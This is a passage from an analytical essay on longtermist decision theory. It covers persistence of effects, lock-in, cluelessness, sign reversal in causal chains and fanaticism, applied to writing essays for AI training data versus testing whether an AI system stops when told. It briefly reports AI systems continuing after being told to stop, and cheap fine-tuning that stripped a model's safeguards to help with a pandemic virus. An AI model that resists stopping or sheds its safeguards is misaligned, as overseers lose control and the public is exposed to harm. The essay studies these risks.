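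Suppose cancelling events occur at an average rate of λ a year. (Tarsney calls this rate *r*, but that letter already stands for survival between generations.) The chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−λt), which shrinks by the same proportion every year, as *r*ⁿ does every generation. If the good state is worth *v* a year more than the bad one, and the attempt raises the chance of reaching it by *p*, the expected value over a very long future is

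*p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−λt) dt ≈ *p* × *v* / λ

Tarsney considers a funder who could spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. The public health spending would yield 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as one unit of value. To estimate *p* for the extinction spending, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing that risk for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He counts value only after the thousand years end.

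If people never leave the solar system and the Earth keeps producing about as much well-being as it does today, *v* is 600,000 units a year. The product *p* × *v* is then 0.000000012, so reducing extinction risk beats public health only if λ is below 0.000000012 a year, which is less than one cancelling event in about 83 million years.

Tarsney's other version of the model assumes that people settle the stars:

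- Settlement begins in the year 3022 and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light.
- An average star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today.
- The process can continue until the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years, although this limit hardly affects the comparison.

The volume of settled space grows with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts ten times as long can reach about a thousand times as many stars. The required rate is now much easier to meet, at 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event in about 7,400 years.

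Tarsney chose most of these figures to be unfavourable to the far future. If the million dollars reduced risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much well-being as today, the threshold would be 0.006 a year even for a civilisation that never reached the stars. Changing these two guesses moves the threshold by a factor of 500,000. Allowing for uncertainty also strengthens the case for the far future. Tarsney shows that the grant is worth about 47 units if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and a one-in-a-thousand chance that λ is then at most a millionth a year. He is uneasy about that result because it relies on such small probabilities.

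Tarsney's example concerns extinction, which is unusually hard to reverse. He thinks that changes to values and institutions are easier to undo, or to achieve later if people fail now, so they probably have a higher λ. An AI system's character is even easier to change, because a company can do it with its next release. Even if *r* is as high as 0.9, with a new generation each year, the equivalent λ is about 0.105 a year, nearly 800 times the threshold for a future of interstellar settlement. The chance that the trait would last even to the start of Tarsney's far future is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁶. Anyone who multiplies the value of the whole future by the chance that her essays affect the next model has left out the chance that the effect lasts.

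A trait doesn't always have to last that long. If a system obeys an instruction to stop in 2030 and this averts a catastrophe, the lasting effect is humanity's survival, even if the next model loses the habit. Then *n* counts only the generations between her essays and the dangerous moment. MacAskill and Davidson likewise expect most of the impact of AI character to come before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is a better defence of the essay option than claiming that her influence will last forever, but it holds only if this habit would avert the catastrophe and her essays reach the model involved in time.

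### If a lasting arrangement forms soon

A constant *r* also assumes that the future will stay as turbulent as the present. If the world settles into a lasting arrangement after two or three more generations of AI, an effect has to survive only those generations. With *r* = 0.5, the chance of surviving three generations is one in eight, compared with about one in a thousand for ten.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values without error, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change over time because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An AI system can be copied exactly, and many copies can check one another for changes.

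MacAskill extends the case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several developments that could make present choices last, including AI-enforced institutions, a worldwide concentration of power, space settlement and the first people who do not die of old age. He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where a group that secures its position for a limited time can use that time to secure it for longer. He thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects, but writes that he is not very confident.

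A small chance of lock-in can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *r* is 0.5 for the next ten generations, and a 10% chance that the world locks in at once, so that *r* is 1. The chance that an effect lasts ten generations is then

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Averaging the two values of *r* first would give 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, which underestimates the chance by a factor of 40. Nearly all of the 0.10 comes from the possibility of lock-in, so the estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for lock-in's 10% probability.

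This evidence is thin. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could shape the very long-run future. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Some of MacAskill's mechanisms could also work against lock-in. Beings that can redesign themselves might fix their values permanently or change them faster than humans ever have.

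Lock-in would also have to preserve the particular trait she influenced. A group that seized power with the help of AI might fix its systems' loyalty permanently but retrain everything else about them. Her essays would also need to have reached a model before lock-in. If lock-in comes within a year or two, a crawler may not have collected them yet, whereas a developer could already have acted on her test. If it comes after many more generations of models, the essays' effect has probably faded. Lock-in would therefore preserve their effect mainly if it came between these two times, and she would need separate evidence to expect that.

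### Who can influence the character of AI

The published summary of MacAskill's interview with Robert Wiblin calls AI character "the most underrated lever for a good future". That is the summary's wording, but MacAskill's view is similar. He and Davidson have written that AI character gets far too little attention, and that working out what characters AI systems should have and getting companies to build them is among the most valuable things anyone can do today.

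MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies to an employer who chooses the personality of the whole future workforce. That choice might matter in rare emergencies. During the 1991 Soviet coup, commanders refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup collapsed. An AI system in a similar position might obey or refuse, depending on how a company had trained it. Effects might also build up over hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations, such as those in which people ask how to vote. Alignment researchers have told MacAskill and Davidson that good character training helps models behave well in new situations. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the results of Tice and colleagues.

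If these estimates of the influence are right, it belongs mainly to the people who write a company's specification and choose its training data. They can add half a billion tokens of good examples at the best point in training, and retrain the model if they don't like the result. An outsider can do neither, and would have to influence those people or become one of them.

She might have some influence through public opinion. MacAskill and Davidson think that people have not yet formed firm expectations of how AI should behave. People might come to expect ethical commitments from AI and be horrified when a system helps with something wrong, or they might see AI as a mere instrument. Companies would build AI to fit whichever expectation took hold, and regulators might write it into law, so either outcome could last. Public attitudes to nuclear power and the pesticide DDT changed greatly, so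 attitudes to AI may still be easy to change.

Essays could help form the expectation that an AI system should stop when told, even if no model ever learned from them. They would be one influence among many on what readers believe. A published test could also help by showing readers that a system they already use sometimes continues after being told to stop.

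## Checking the direction of the effect

The essays could reach a model and change it in a way that survives later training, and still do harm. Suppose the model learns to stop whenever anyone tells it to. A nurse could then stop it from giving a patient the wrong drug, but a thief could also stop it from checking payments for fraud. Even if every step in the chain happens, the overall effect could be good or bad.

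An effect can also change direction partway along the causal chain. When Tice and colleagues trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI, the effect seemed slightly harmful at first but was beneficial by the end of later training. Anyone who judged the documents by the first measurement would have been wrong about the direction of their final effect.

### How a long chain loses its direction

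Suppose every link in a chain passes on some effect, but each link keeps the intended sign with probability *q* and reverses it with probability 1 − *q*. (Earlier, *q* described a whole act. Here it describes one link.) Write +1 for a link that keeps the sign and −1 for one that reverses it. The average for a single link is

*q* × (+1) + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

The sign at the end of the chain is the product of the signs of all the links, because a second reversal undoes the first. If the links are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the expected sign after *n* links is

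(2*q* − 1)ⁿ

An expected sign of 1 means that the effect certainly has the intended sign, and 0 means that it is as likely to harm as to help. With *q* = 0.8 and five links, the expected sign is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The effect then has a 54% chance of helping, even though each link is fairly reliable.

| Chance that each link keeps the sign | Two links | Five links | Ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
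| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |

A long chain therefore loses expected value for two reasons: it may have no effect, and any effect it has may be harmful. If the five-link chain has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting the outcome, and the possible harm is as large as the possible good, its expected value equals that of a one-in-13-million chance of an effect that is certain to be good.

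The probability *q* that a link preserves the direction of an effect varies between real links, so the person with a free month should calculate 2*q* − 1 for each one and multiply the results. A web crawler may miss her essay but is very unlikely to reverse its meaning, so *q* is close to 1 there. Reversals are more likely where people react to something, or where a model generalizes from the text during training. If *q* is one half at any link, the product is zero, however reliable the other links are. A link with a *q* of 0.2 is more useful, because she can expect it to reverse her effect and plan accordingly.

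### When a small error reverses the verdict

The forum post *Altruism Under Extreme Uncertainty* describes an act with a 0.051% chance of doing good, a 0.049% chance of doing harm, and otherwise no effect. If the good and the harm are equally large, the act's expected value is the same as that of a 0.002% chance, or one in 50,000, of doing good with no risk of harm. With 100,000 people at stake, that is two people helped in expectation.

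If the true chance of harm is 0.052%, the estimate was wrong by only about 6%, but the act harms one person on balance. An error of 4% in either figure would wipe out the advantage, and nobody can estimate the side effects of an essay that precisely.

One reader of the post objected that it confused a small chance of having an effect with not knowing whether the effect would be good or bad. A vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but a voter who knows which candidate is better knows the direction of its effect. Another reader answered that nobody knows which candidate is better for the very long run. So the objection works for someone who cares about the next few years of government, but it is much weaker for someone who counts every later century.

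Another objection is that a probability already accounts for uncertainty about it. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel on average, and a strict maximiser should still act on the 0.002 points. The arithmetic is correct, but people tend to look harder for the benefits of a plan they like than for its harms, and a bias of 4% is easy to acquire.

The post uses the historical example of China's one-child policy. It argues that the birth rate would have fallen anyway as the country industrialised, and that the policy caused great suffering and distorted the population's balance of ages and sexes. A reader replied that fears of famine had been reasonable until new farming methods, which nobody could have predicted, raised the food supply. On either account, the planners were confident about the direction of the policy's effect, but that direction depended on something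 they had not foreseen.

### Good reasons on both sides

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, describes a harder case, in which a person can see reasons pointing both ways. Complex cluelessness arises between two acts when all of the following hold:

1. She has some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better.
2. She has some reason to think the same of the other act.
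3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Unlike the opposite stories in simple cluelessness, these reasons are of different kinds, so they don't cancel.

Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect people from malaria. Evaluators have good data on how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children of her own. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents choose to have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good. Outside funding may also make governments less inclined to provide health care. Together these side effects may be much larger than the benefit to the child. Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires treating a claim and its denial as equally likely just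 because the arguments are inconclusive.

Decisions about whether to take a job, have children or give up caffeine have the same structure, yet most people make them without much distress. Greaves concludes that either the distress about charity is also excessive, or the three conditions do not capture what causes it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction itself fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

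Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, tries to explain the distinction between harmless and complex cluelessness by how an effect comes about. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. By contrast, a pedestrian's delay leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other accidents also happen as they did. Friederich thinks cluelessness is usually harmless when the unforeseen effects are like the birth, and usually complex when a person has reason to expect important effects that, like the lamp turning on, would follow in many different circumstances.

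On this account, she should worry about people's predictable reactions rather than the tiny disturbance that any text causes in a model's training. If an AI system passes more safety tests, for instance, customers will probably trust it with more important work, which could be good or bad.

### A range instead of a number

Someone who knows nothing about the weather in a distant city might put the chance of rain there tomorrow at between 10% and 60%, and refuse to narrow it further. This range is an imprecise probability. Formally, she holds a set of probability assignments, each consistent with her evidence. One act is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every assignment in the set and higher on at least one.

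Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate this with invented numbers for a choice between two donations. One buys bed nets and saves a child, which is worth 10. The other grants a wish to a seriously ill child, which is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the expected value is

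1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

If she pays for the nets, the population may grow, and the chance *p* of running out lies somewhere between 30% and 80%. The expected value is

10 + *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 50 = 60 − 150*p*

which is 15 at one end of the range and −60 at the other. The nets are better if *p* is below 36% and worse if it is above, and her evidence allows both. Neither donation is better than the other.

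The two options are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly larger benefit from the nets would make the nets the better option. But raising the child's benefit from 10 to 11 only moves the range to between −59 and 16, which still includes 6.

Kollin and colleagues took the case from the work of Mogensen, whose *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) combines this kind of deep uncertainty with the maximality rule, under which a person may choose any act unless some other act is better on every probability assignment she allows. Both donations are then permissible. Mogensen argues that many of the rankings proposed by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, are in tension with such apparently reasonable assumptions.

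Kollin and colleagues, among them Anthony Di Giovanni, argue more broadly that the ranges should be wide enough to leave people clueless about the long-term consequences of their acts. Their reason is that people know there are important possibilities they have never thought of, and have no principled way to decide how probable those possibilities are. If they are right, the person with a free month can't say whether the total effect of her essays is good or bad, and the same is true of her test.

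### Making a best guess anyway

She still has to decide how to use the month. On the orthodox view of probability, a rational person settles on one best guess for each possibility, by whatever means, and then compares expected values as usual. Greaves allows that this view may be right. Its defenders can also fairly object that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, since the donor's evidence hardly favours 30% to 80% over 25% to 85%.

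But a best guess can give a definite answer without making it more reliable. The donor has little reason to choose one number over another, yet her choice determines whether she should save the child. If she guesses 35%, the nets are worth 7.5 and she should save the child. If she guesses 55%, the middle of the range, they are worth −22.5 and she should pay for the wish.

A stronger reply accepts ranges but denies that they are always so wide. Greaves and MacAskill, in a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this level of confidence unjustified. They accept that some outcomes, such as human extinction, might have a clear and lasting value, but deny that people know which acts make those outcomes less likely. They take examples from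 Friederich: reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon, and publicity about a catastrophic risk could give ideas to people who want to cause it.

These examples show that well-meant acts can backfire, but they don't show that the probabilities are evenly balanced or impossible to compare. A person has to look at each act separately. Research on new pathogens and a test of whether an AI system stops are both meant to prevent disasters, but it is much easier to see how somebody could misuse the research than the test.

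### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Many people would say that the donor should save the child and stop worrying about world population. Bracketing is an attempt to turn this intuition into a rule. Kollin and colleagues published two versions in September 2025, and Clifton (2025) presented the idea later that month in *Bracketing cluelessness* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In the simpler version, bottom-up bracketing, the donor sets aside each person for whom she can't tell which option is better and compares the options for everyone else. She can't tell which donation is better for future generations, so she sets them aside. That leaves the two children, and 10 is more than 1, so she buys the nets.

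This version has a serious fault. Suppose options A and B affect three people, and what they get depends on an event whose probability nobody knows:

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

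Option B does more good whatever happens. But nobody can tell which option is better for Bob or which is better for Cara, because both depend on the event. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves Bob and Cara out and recommends option A, which gives Ann one more unit.

Top-down bracketing avoids this by using the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here, all three people together form such a group, so it recommends B. In the donation case, the largest such group is the two children, so it still recommends the nets.

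Both versions can produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such rankings one choice at a time might end up with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues propose a way of applying bracketing to whole plans that prevents this, though they are not confident it is the best way. They suspect it may handle some decisions about gathering information badly, which would be a problem for the test option, since its main product is information. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (Di Giovanni, 2025) extends bracketing to uncertainty about which principles should guide a choice.

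Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours helping people in the near future. That could still include work on AI safety. As a reader of *Altruism Under Extreme Uncertainty* observed, preventing an AI catastrophe could be among the best things to do even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The person with a free month could set aside the distant future and still value her test, because people use the system now and would be better off if it stopped when told. But nearly all the benefit she hopes for from her essays depends on later systems. If she is clueless about those, bracketing leaves little in the essays' favour except what her readers enjoy and learn.

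### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Some arguments that actions can backfire concern AI safety directly. In one recorded case, Yudkowsky's early interest in superhuman AI helped bring about companies that now build the kind of technology he fears. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work has a similar effect. Nielsen most fears the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever uses it, even if no system ever escapes control.

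Nielsen argues that a system which understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases will also understand how to cause them. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use the same techniques to build systems that refuse less. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. On this argument, alignment work brings powerful systems closer but leaves the world vulnerable to the ones that nobody has aligned.

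This has some historical support. Askell and colleagues wrote their prompt for a harmless assistant as alignment research, and it was also an early step towards a commercial product.

Nielsen himself thinks the best answer is that societies have many other ways to deal with dangerous technologies. They can control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material and use the police and intelligence agencies. They have usually dealt with problems as they arose, as with the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this to work for a while but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability. Experts can misjudge such jumps badly. Admiral William Leahy, who described himself as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

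Another answer depends on what would have happened anyway. If companies would reach the same capabilities a month later without a given piece of alignment work, the work's downside is one month of lost time, and its benefit is however much safer it makes the systems. Nielsen's argument is strongest against work that makes systems more useful or cheaper to build, and much weaker against work such as testing whether laboratories screen their orders properly.

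### The climber who is bound to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a more abstract argument. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her get higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
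2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which anyone who dislikes the conclusion must say which premise is false.

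Most people would start with the claim that failure is certain. Suppose a low fall does damage *L*, a high fall does damage *H*, and the chalk reduces the chance of a fall from 1 to *f*. The chalk then reduces the expected damage if

*f* × *H* < *L*, or *f* < *L* / *H*

If a high fall is ten times as bad, the chalk has to prevent more than nine falls in ten. If the possible damage grows without limit, *f* has to shrink towards zero. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can be this effective, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes more precision than causing damage does. If AI helps to improve its own safety measures, its power to do harm will also grow, and a brief period in which that power outpaces the safety measures could be disastrous.

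The formula also shows a weakness in the argument, which Cappelen and colleagues partly concede in a note. If damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might kill her. Above that height, *H* equals *L*, and anything that makes a fall less likely is worth having. Someone who thinks that AI companies will soon build dangerously powerful systems whatever anyone does should therefore favour safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the damage from AI may have no clear maximum, since AI might do things worse than killing everyone.

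Defenders of safety work have other answers, which Cappelen and colleagues also discuss. Some safety measures reduce the damage of a failure, as a net does for a falling climber. People may also learn enough from one failure to prevent later ones, or the benefits gained before a failure may outweigh the damage.

Testing whether a system stops when told can both reduce harm and add to it. A system that stops when told does less damage once something goes wrong, but a hospital that trusts it to stop may give it more power over patients. Before she starts, the person with a free month could ask the developer whether it would delay or restrict a system that failed her test. If it would, the test can also limit the power given to a system that fails.

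### What short routes can correct

A short chain has fewer places for a reversal, but its greatest advantage is that someone can watch it. Suppose each link keeps the intended sign with probability 0.8, and an observer notices and corrects three-quarters of the reversals. The probability rises to

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95

The expected sign is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, after four observable links, and 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, after four that nobody can observe. If only the first three are observable, it is 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 0.44.

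She can check several links in the test chain. She can repeat the test, ask how engineers interpreted her report, and add new tasks in case the system has learned to stop only on the original ones. Even if a later model stopped more often, that would be little evidence that the essays had an effect, because something else might have caused the change.

Observation doesn't settle the effects on the far future. The evidence that bed nets save lives is unusually good, and Greaves still uses them as the main example of complex cluelessness. A test that works perfectly might encourage people to rely on AI a little sooner, with consequences that nobody can trace. If the final step from "this system stops when told" to "the distant future goes better" has a *q* of one half, the expected sign for the distant future is zero, however carefully she watched the earlier steps. If *q* is an imprecise probability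 that spans one half, the sign is indeterminate.

Friederich reports that Greaves has suggested responding to complex cluelessness by choosing acts mainly for their expected long-term effects. Friederich answers that this may make the cluelessness worse, because the results of attempts to shape the long term are inherently hard to predict. He is more hopeful about efforts to do good in the near term. If he is right, the test has an advantage as long as its near-term benefits matter in themselves. Someone who cares only about the state of the world in a million years can't claim that advantage without evidence for the final step.

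### Signs that the direction is unknown

One warning sign is that someone could tell an equally plausible story for the opposite effect. The essays might teach models to stop when told, but people who read about many well-behaved machines might also watch real ones less closely and order them to stop less often. The opposite story needs about as much support as the original, since anyone can invent a poor one. The original story has some experimental support, at least when a model is trained on a great many such documents, so the person should look for evidence of how fiction affects people's trust in machines before treating the two stories as equal.

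She should also be suspicious if the verdict changes when she alters one of her guesses by a few per cent, as it did with 0.051% and 0.049%, or if it depends on how rival companies or hostile users will react. Disagreement among well-informed people who share her aim is another reason for suspicion, especially if they disagree about whether the act helps and not just how much.

Before she starts, she can write down what she would expect to see if her act did harm. For the test, she would expect a system that carries on more often after the developer's changes, or one that stops only on her original tasks. If she can't name any such observation for the essays, she can't find out whether they have backfired.

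## Deciding how much a tiny chance of a vast result should count

Suppose the person with a free month has checked every link in her essay chain, including the direction of the effect, and still finds a one in ten billion chance that the essays will prevent human extinction. If ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, as in Balfour's dialogue, the essays would save an expected 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁶, or one million, lives. To keep the comparison simple, suppose her test would certainly save one life this year and have no other effect.

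A million is far more than one, yet many people would be reluctant to let someone die for the sake of the essays. The estimate of a million may be bad, or it may be sound and she may still be free not to act on it. She should examine the estimate first, because no decision rule can correct a wrong one.

### Correcting the estimate

A new restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, despite its lower average. Holden Karnofsky used this comparison in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), which he wrote for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He noted that BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. With the same ten reviews added, the new restaurant would score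 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

The extra reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes about a quantity before she sees the evidence at hand. A Bayesian adjustment combines the prior with a new estimate and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and variance *v*, and the estimate is *X*, with normally distributed error and a standard error of *d*. The adjusted value is

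(*m*/*v* + *X*/*d*²) / (1/*v* + 1/*d*²)

With a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this becomes *X* / (1 + *d*²). One unit of value is then one standard deviation of the prior, or roughly the difference between an ordinary month's work and a good one. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 5, and the same estimate with a standard error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. An estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000 shrinks to

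1,000 / (1 + 1,000²) ≈ 0.001

Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging. If the error is always as large as the claim, the adjusted value is *X* / (1 + *X*²), which gets smaller as the claim gets bigger. A mugger who threatens a hundred people then deserves less attention than one who threatens a single person. Karnofsky objected to multiplying several rough guesses and treating the product as the expected value, not to expected value itself. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* makes a related criticism of formal methods that treat a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent.

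The adjustment matters most when she has many options. Suppose she considers a hundred ways to spend the month, all of them worth nothing, and estimates the value of each with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the hundred will average about 2.5. The option that looks best is usually one whose value she has overestimated, a problem known as the optimiser's curse.

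Suppose one of the hundred works through a long causal chain, so she can estimate its value only with a standard error of 1,000. It will have the highest estimate about half the time, and that estimate will then average about 800. Someone who looks for the act with the highest expected value will therefore tend to pick the one whose value is most uncertain to her.

Karnofsky and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser both proposed Bayesian adjustments to correct for the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that this is less straightforward than Muehlhauser suggested. The right prior would remove the curse, but it may be as hard to work out as the right estimate. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general, and he pointed out that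 nobody has the figures for any of these groups.

### A prior that rules out emergencies

The normal prior also gives extremely low probability to large values. With a variance of 1, it makes a value of 10 about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable than a value of 0. Suppose an astronomer calculates that an asteroid will hit a city, and estimates that her warning is worth 1,000 units, with a standard error of 100. Her evidence leaves almost no doubt that the danger is real, yet the formula shrinks the estimate to 0.1. Most acts have modest effects, but a few have enormous ones, and a normal prior makes those far too improbable.

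A different prior can give a very different answer. Suppose one act in 10,000 is worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth nothing. She finds evidence about an act that is ten times as likely if the act is valuable than if it is worthless. The probability that the act is valuable rises to about one in 1,000, so its expected value is about 1, compared with 0.001 under the normal prior. One reader of *How much do you believe your results?*, a forum post on the same problem, also concluded that the answer depends heavily on how a person models the true values and the noise. If she has already lowered her probabilities because big claims are usually wrong, she should not shrink the result again, since that would count the same doubt twice.

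In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) questions talk of "the" expected value of an act, as if it were an objective feature of the world. Clifton discusses Ideal Reflection, the principle that a person's beliefs should match what she expects an ideal version of herself to believe. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that this ideal self would give the essays one chance in 100 million, and a 99% chance that it would give them practically none. Her own estimate should then be one in ten billion. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% case, so she would do better to investigate whether the optimistic case is true than to argue about decision rules.

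If she has done all this and the one in ten billion still stands, she has to decide what to do with it.

### The devil's bargains

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Thomas explains why every answer has a drawback. The argument comes from a paper Thomas wrote with Nick Beckstead, based on a chapter of Beckstead's doctoral thesis. For illustration, it assumes that adding people with good lives makes the world better.

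1. God gives you a machine that will certainly create 100 people with good lives when you press its button.
2. Before you press it, the devil offers you another machine, which creates ten times as many people. Its chance of working is lower by only a billionth of 1%. You accept.
3. He makes the same kind of offer again and again. After *k* trades, you have a (1 − 10⁻¹¹)ᵏ chance of creating 100 × 10ᵏ people.
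4. After about 23 trillion trades, the chance that your machine works is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. You press the button, and it falls to pieces.

Each trade seemed like an improvement, but the last machine seems much worse than the first. At least one of these impressions must be wrong, unless each machine can be better than the one before it and the last still be worse than the first.

Thomas calls accepting the last machine recklessness. A reckless theory implies that any chance of a large enough finite good, however tiny the chance, is better than a given smaller good for certain. On a timid theory, one of the trades is not an improvement, so a minute loss of probability sometimes outweighs any gain in the size of the prize. On a non-transitive theory, every trade is an improvement, yet the first machine is still better than the last. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels think "better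 than" can work this way, although someone who chose like this might pay for every trade and then pay again to get her first machine back.

### Accepting the long shot

Recklessness is essentially what other philosophers call fanaticism. Anyone who maximises plain expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept it. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, shows that the problem also arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is right and weigh the theories by expected value.

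The traditional argument for plain expected value is that, over enough independent bets, a person's average gain will almost certainly be close to the expected value of each bet. But at odds of one in ten billion, she would need about seven billion attempts for an even chance of at least one success, far more than she could make in a working life of around 500 months.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, looks instead at the larger series that each decision belongs to, and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want everyone's decisions across that series to have the highest expected value. This argument is persuasive for ordinary risks but weaker for the essays, because even if a billion people each took an independent one-in-ten-billion chance, there would be a 90% probability that none succeeded.

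*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a grimmer example. Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an immense number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will make the offer again. The chance of getting even one head in 20 million tosses is extremely small, but Satan can always promise enough planets to make up for it, so Pascal accepts every time. A policy of refusing would almost certainly have turned out better, so the long-run argument itself counts against maximising here.

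Another argument starts from axioms. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, she behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of a quantity economists call utility. But utility need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. She could satisfy all the axioms and still count the second billion lives for less than the first.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for fanaticism mainly from the drawbacks of the alternatives. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let her choice depend on things it cannot affect, such as how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. This is a real drawback, discussed again below.

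Thomas shows that recklessness has a strange consequence of its own, an obsession with infinity. For any finite utopia and any tiny probability, a reckless person prefers that probability of some huge finite prize to the utopia. An infinite prize at the same odds is at least as good as the finite one, so she must also give up the utopia for the smallest chance of something infinite. Strong enough evidence that the bet will fail can put her off a finite prize, but only certainty that it will fail can put her off an infinite one.

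The other difficulty comes from the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite, so a reckless person values a ticket above any prize it could win. If she has one ticket and can swap it for another, from a separate game, she will wish she had swapped whatever her own ticket wins. She would have the same regret if she had started with the other ticket.

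### Putting a limit on value

Under standard expected utility theory, being timid amounts to having a bounded utility function, in which more lives are always better but their total value never passes some ceiling. One simple version gives *N* lives a value of

*N* / (1 + *N*/*C*)

where *C* is the ceiling. When *N* is much smaller than *C*, each life counts for almost exactly one. When *N* is much larger, the total is close to *C*, and adding more lives makes hardly any difference. A mugger who faces someone with this utility function eventually gains nothing by raising his promise.

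Thomas illustrates the drawback with a cosmic coin toss. The coin has a chance *p* of landing heads and a chance *q*, a trillionth of *p*, of landing on its edge. *X* is a trillion times *n*.

| | People if heads | People if edge | People if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| Option B | *n* + *X* | 0 | 0 |

Option B gives a vastly larger population with a very slightly smaller probability. For some values of *n*, a timid theory must deny that B is better, because *n* people already bring the total close to the ceiling.

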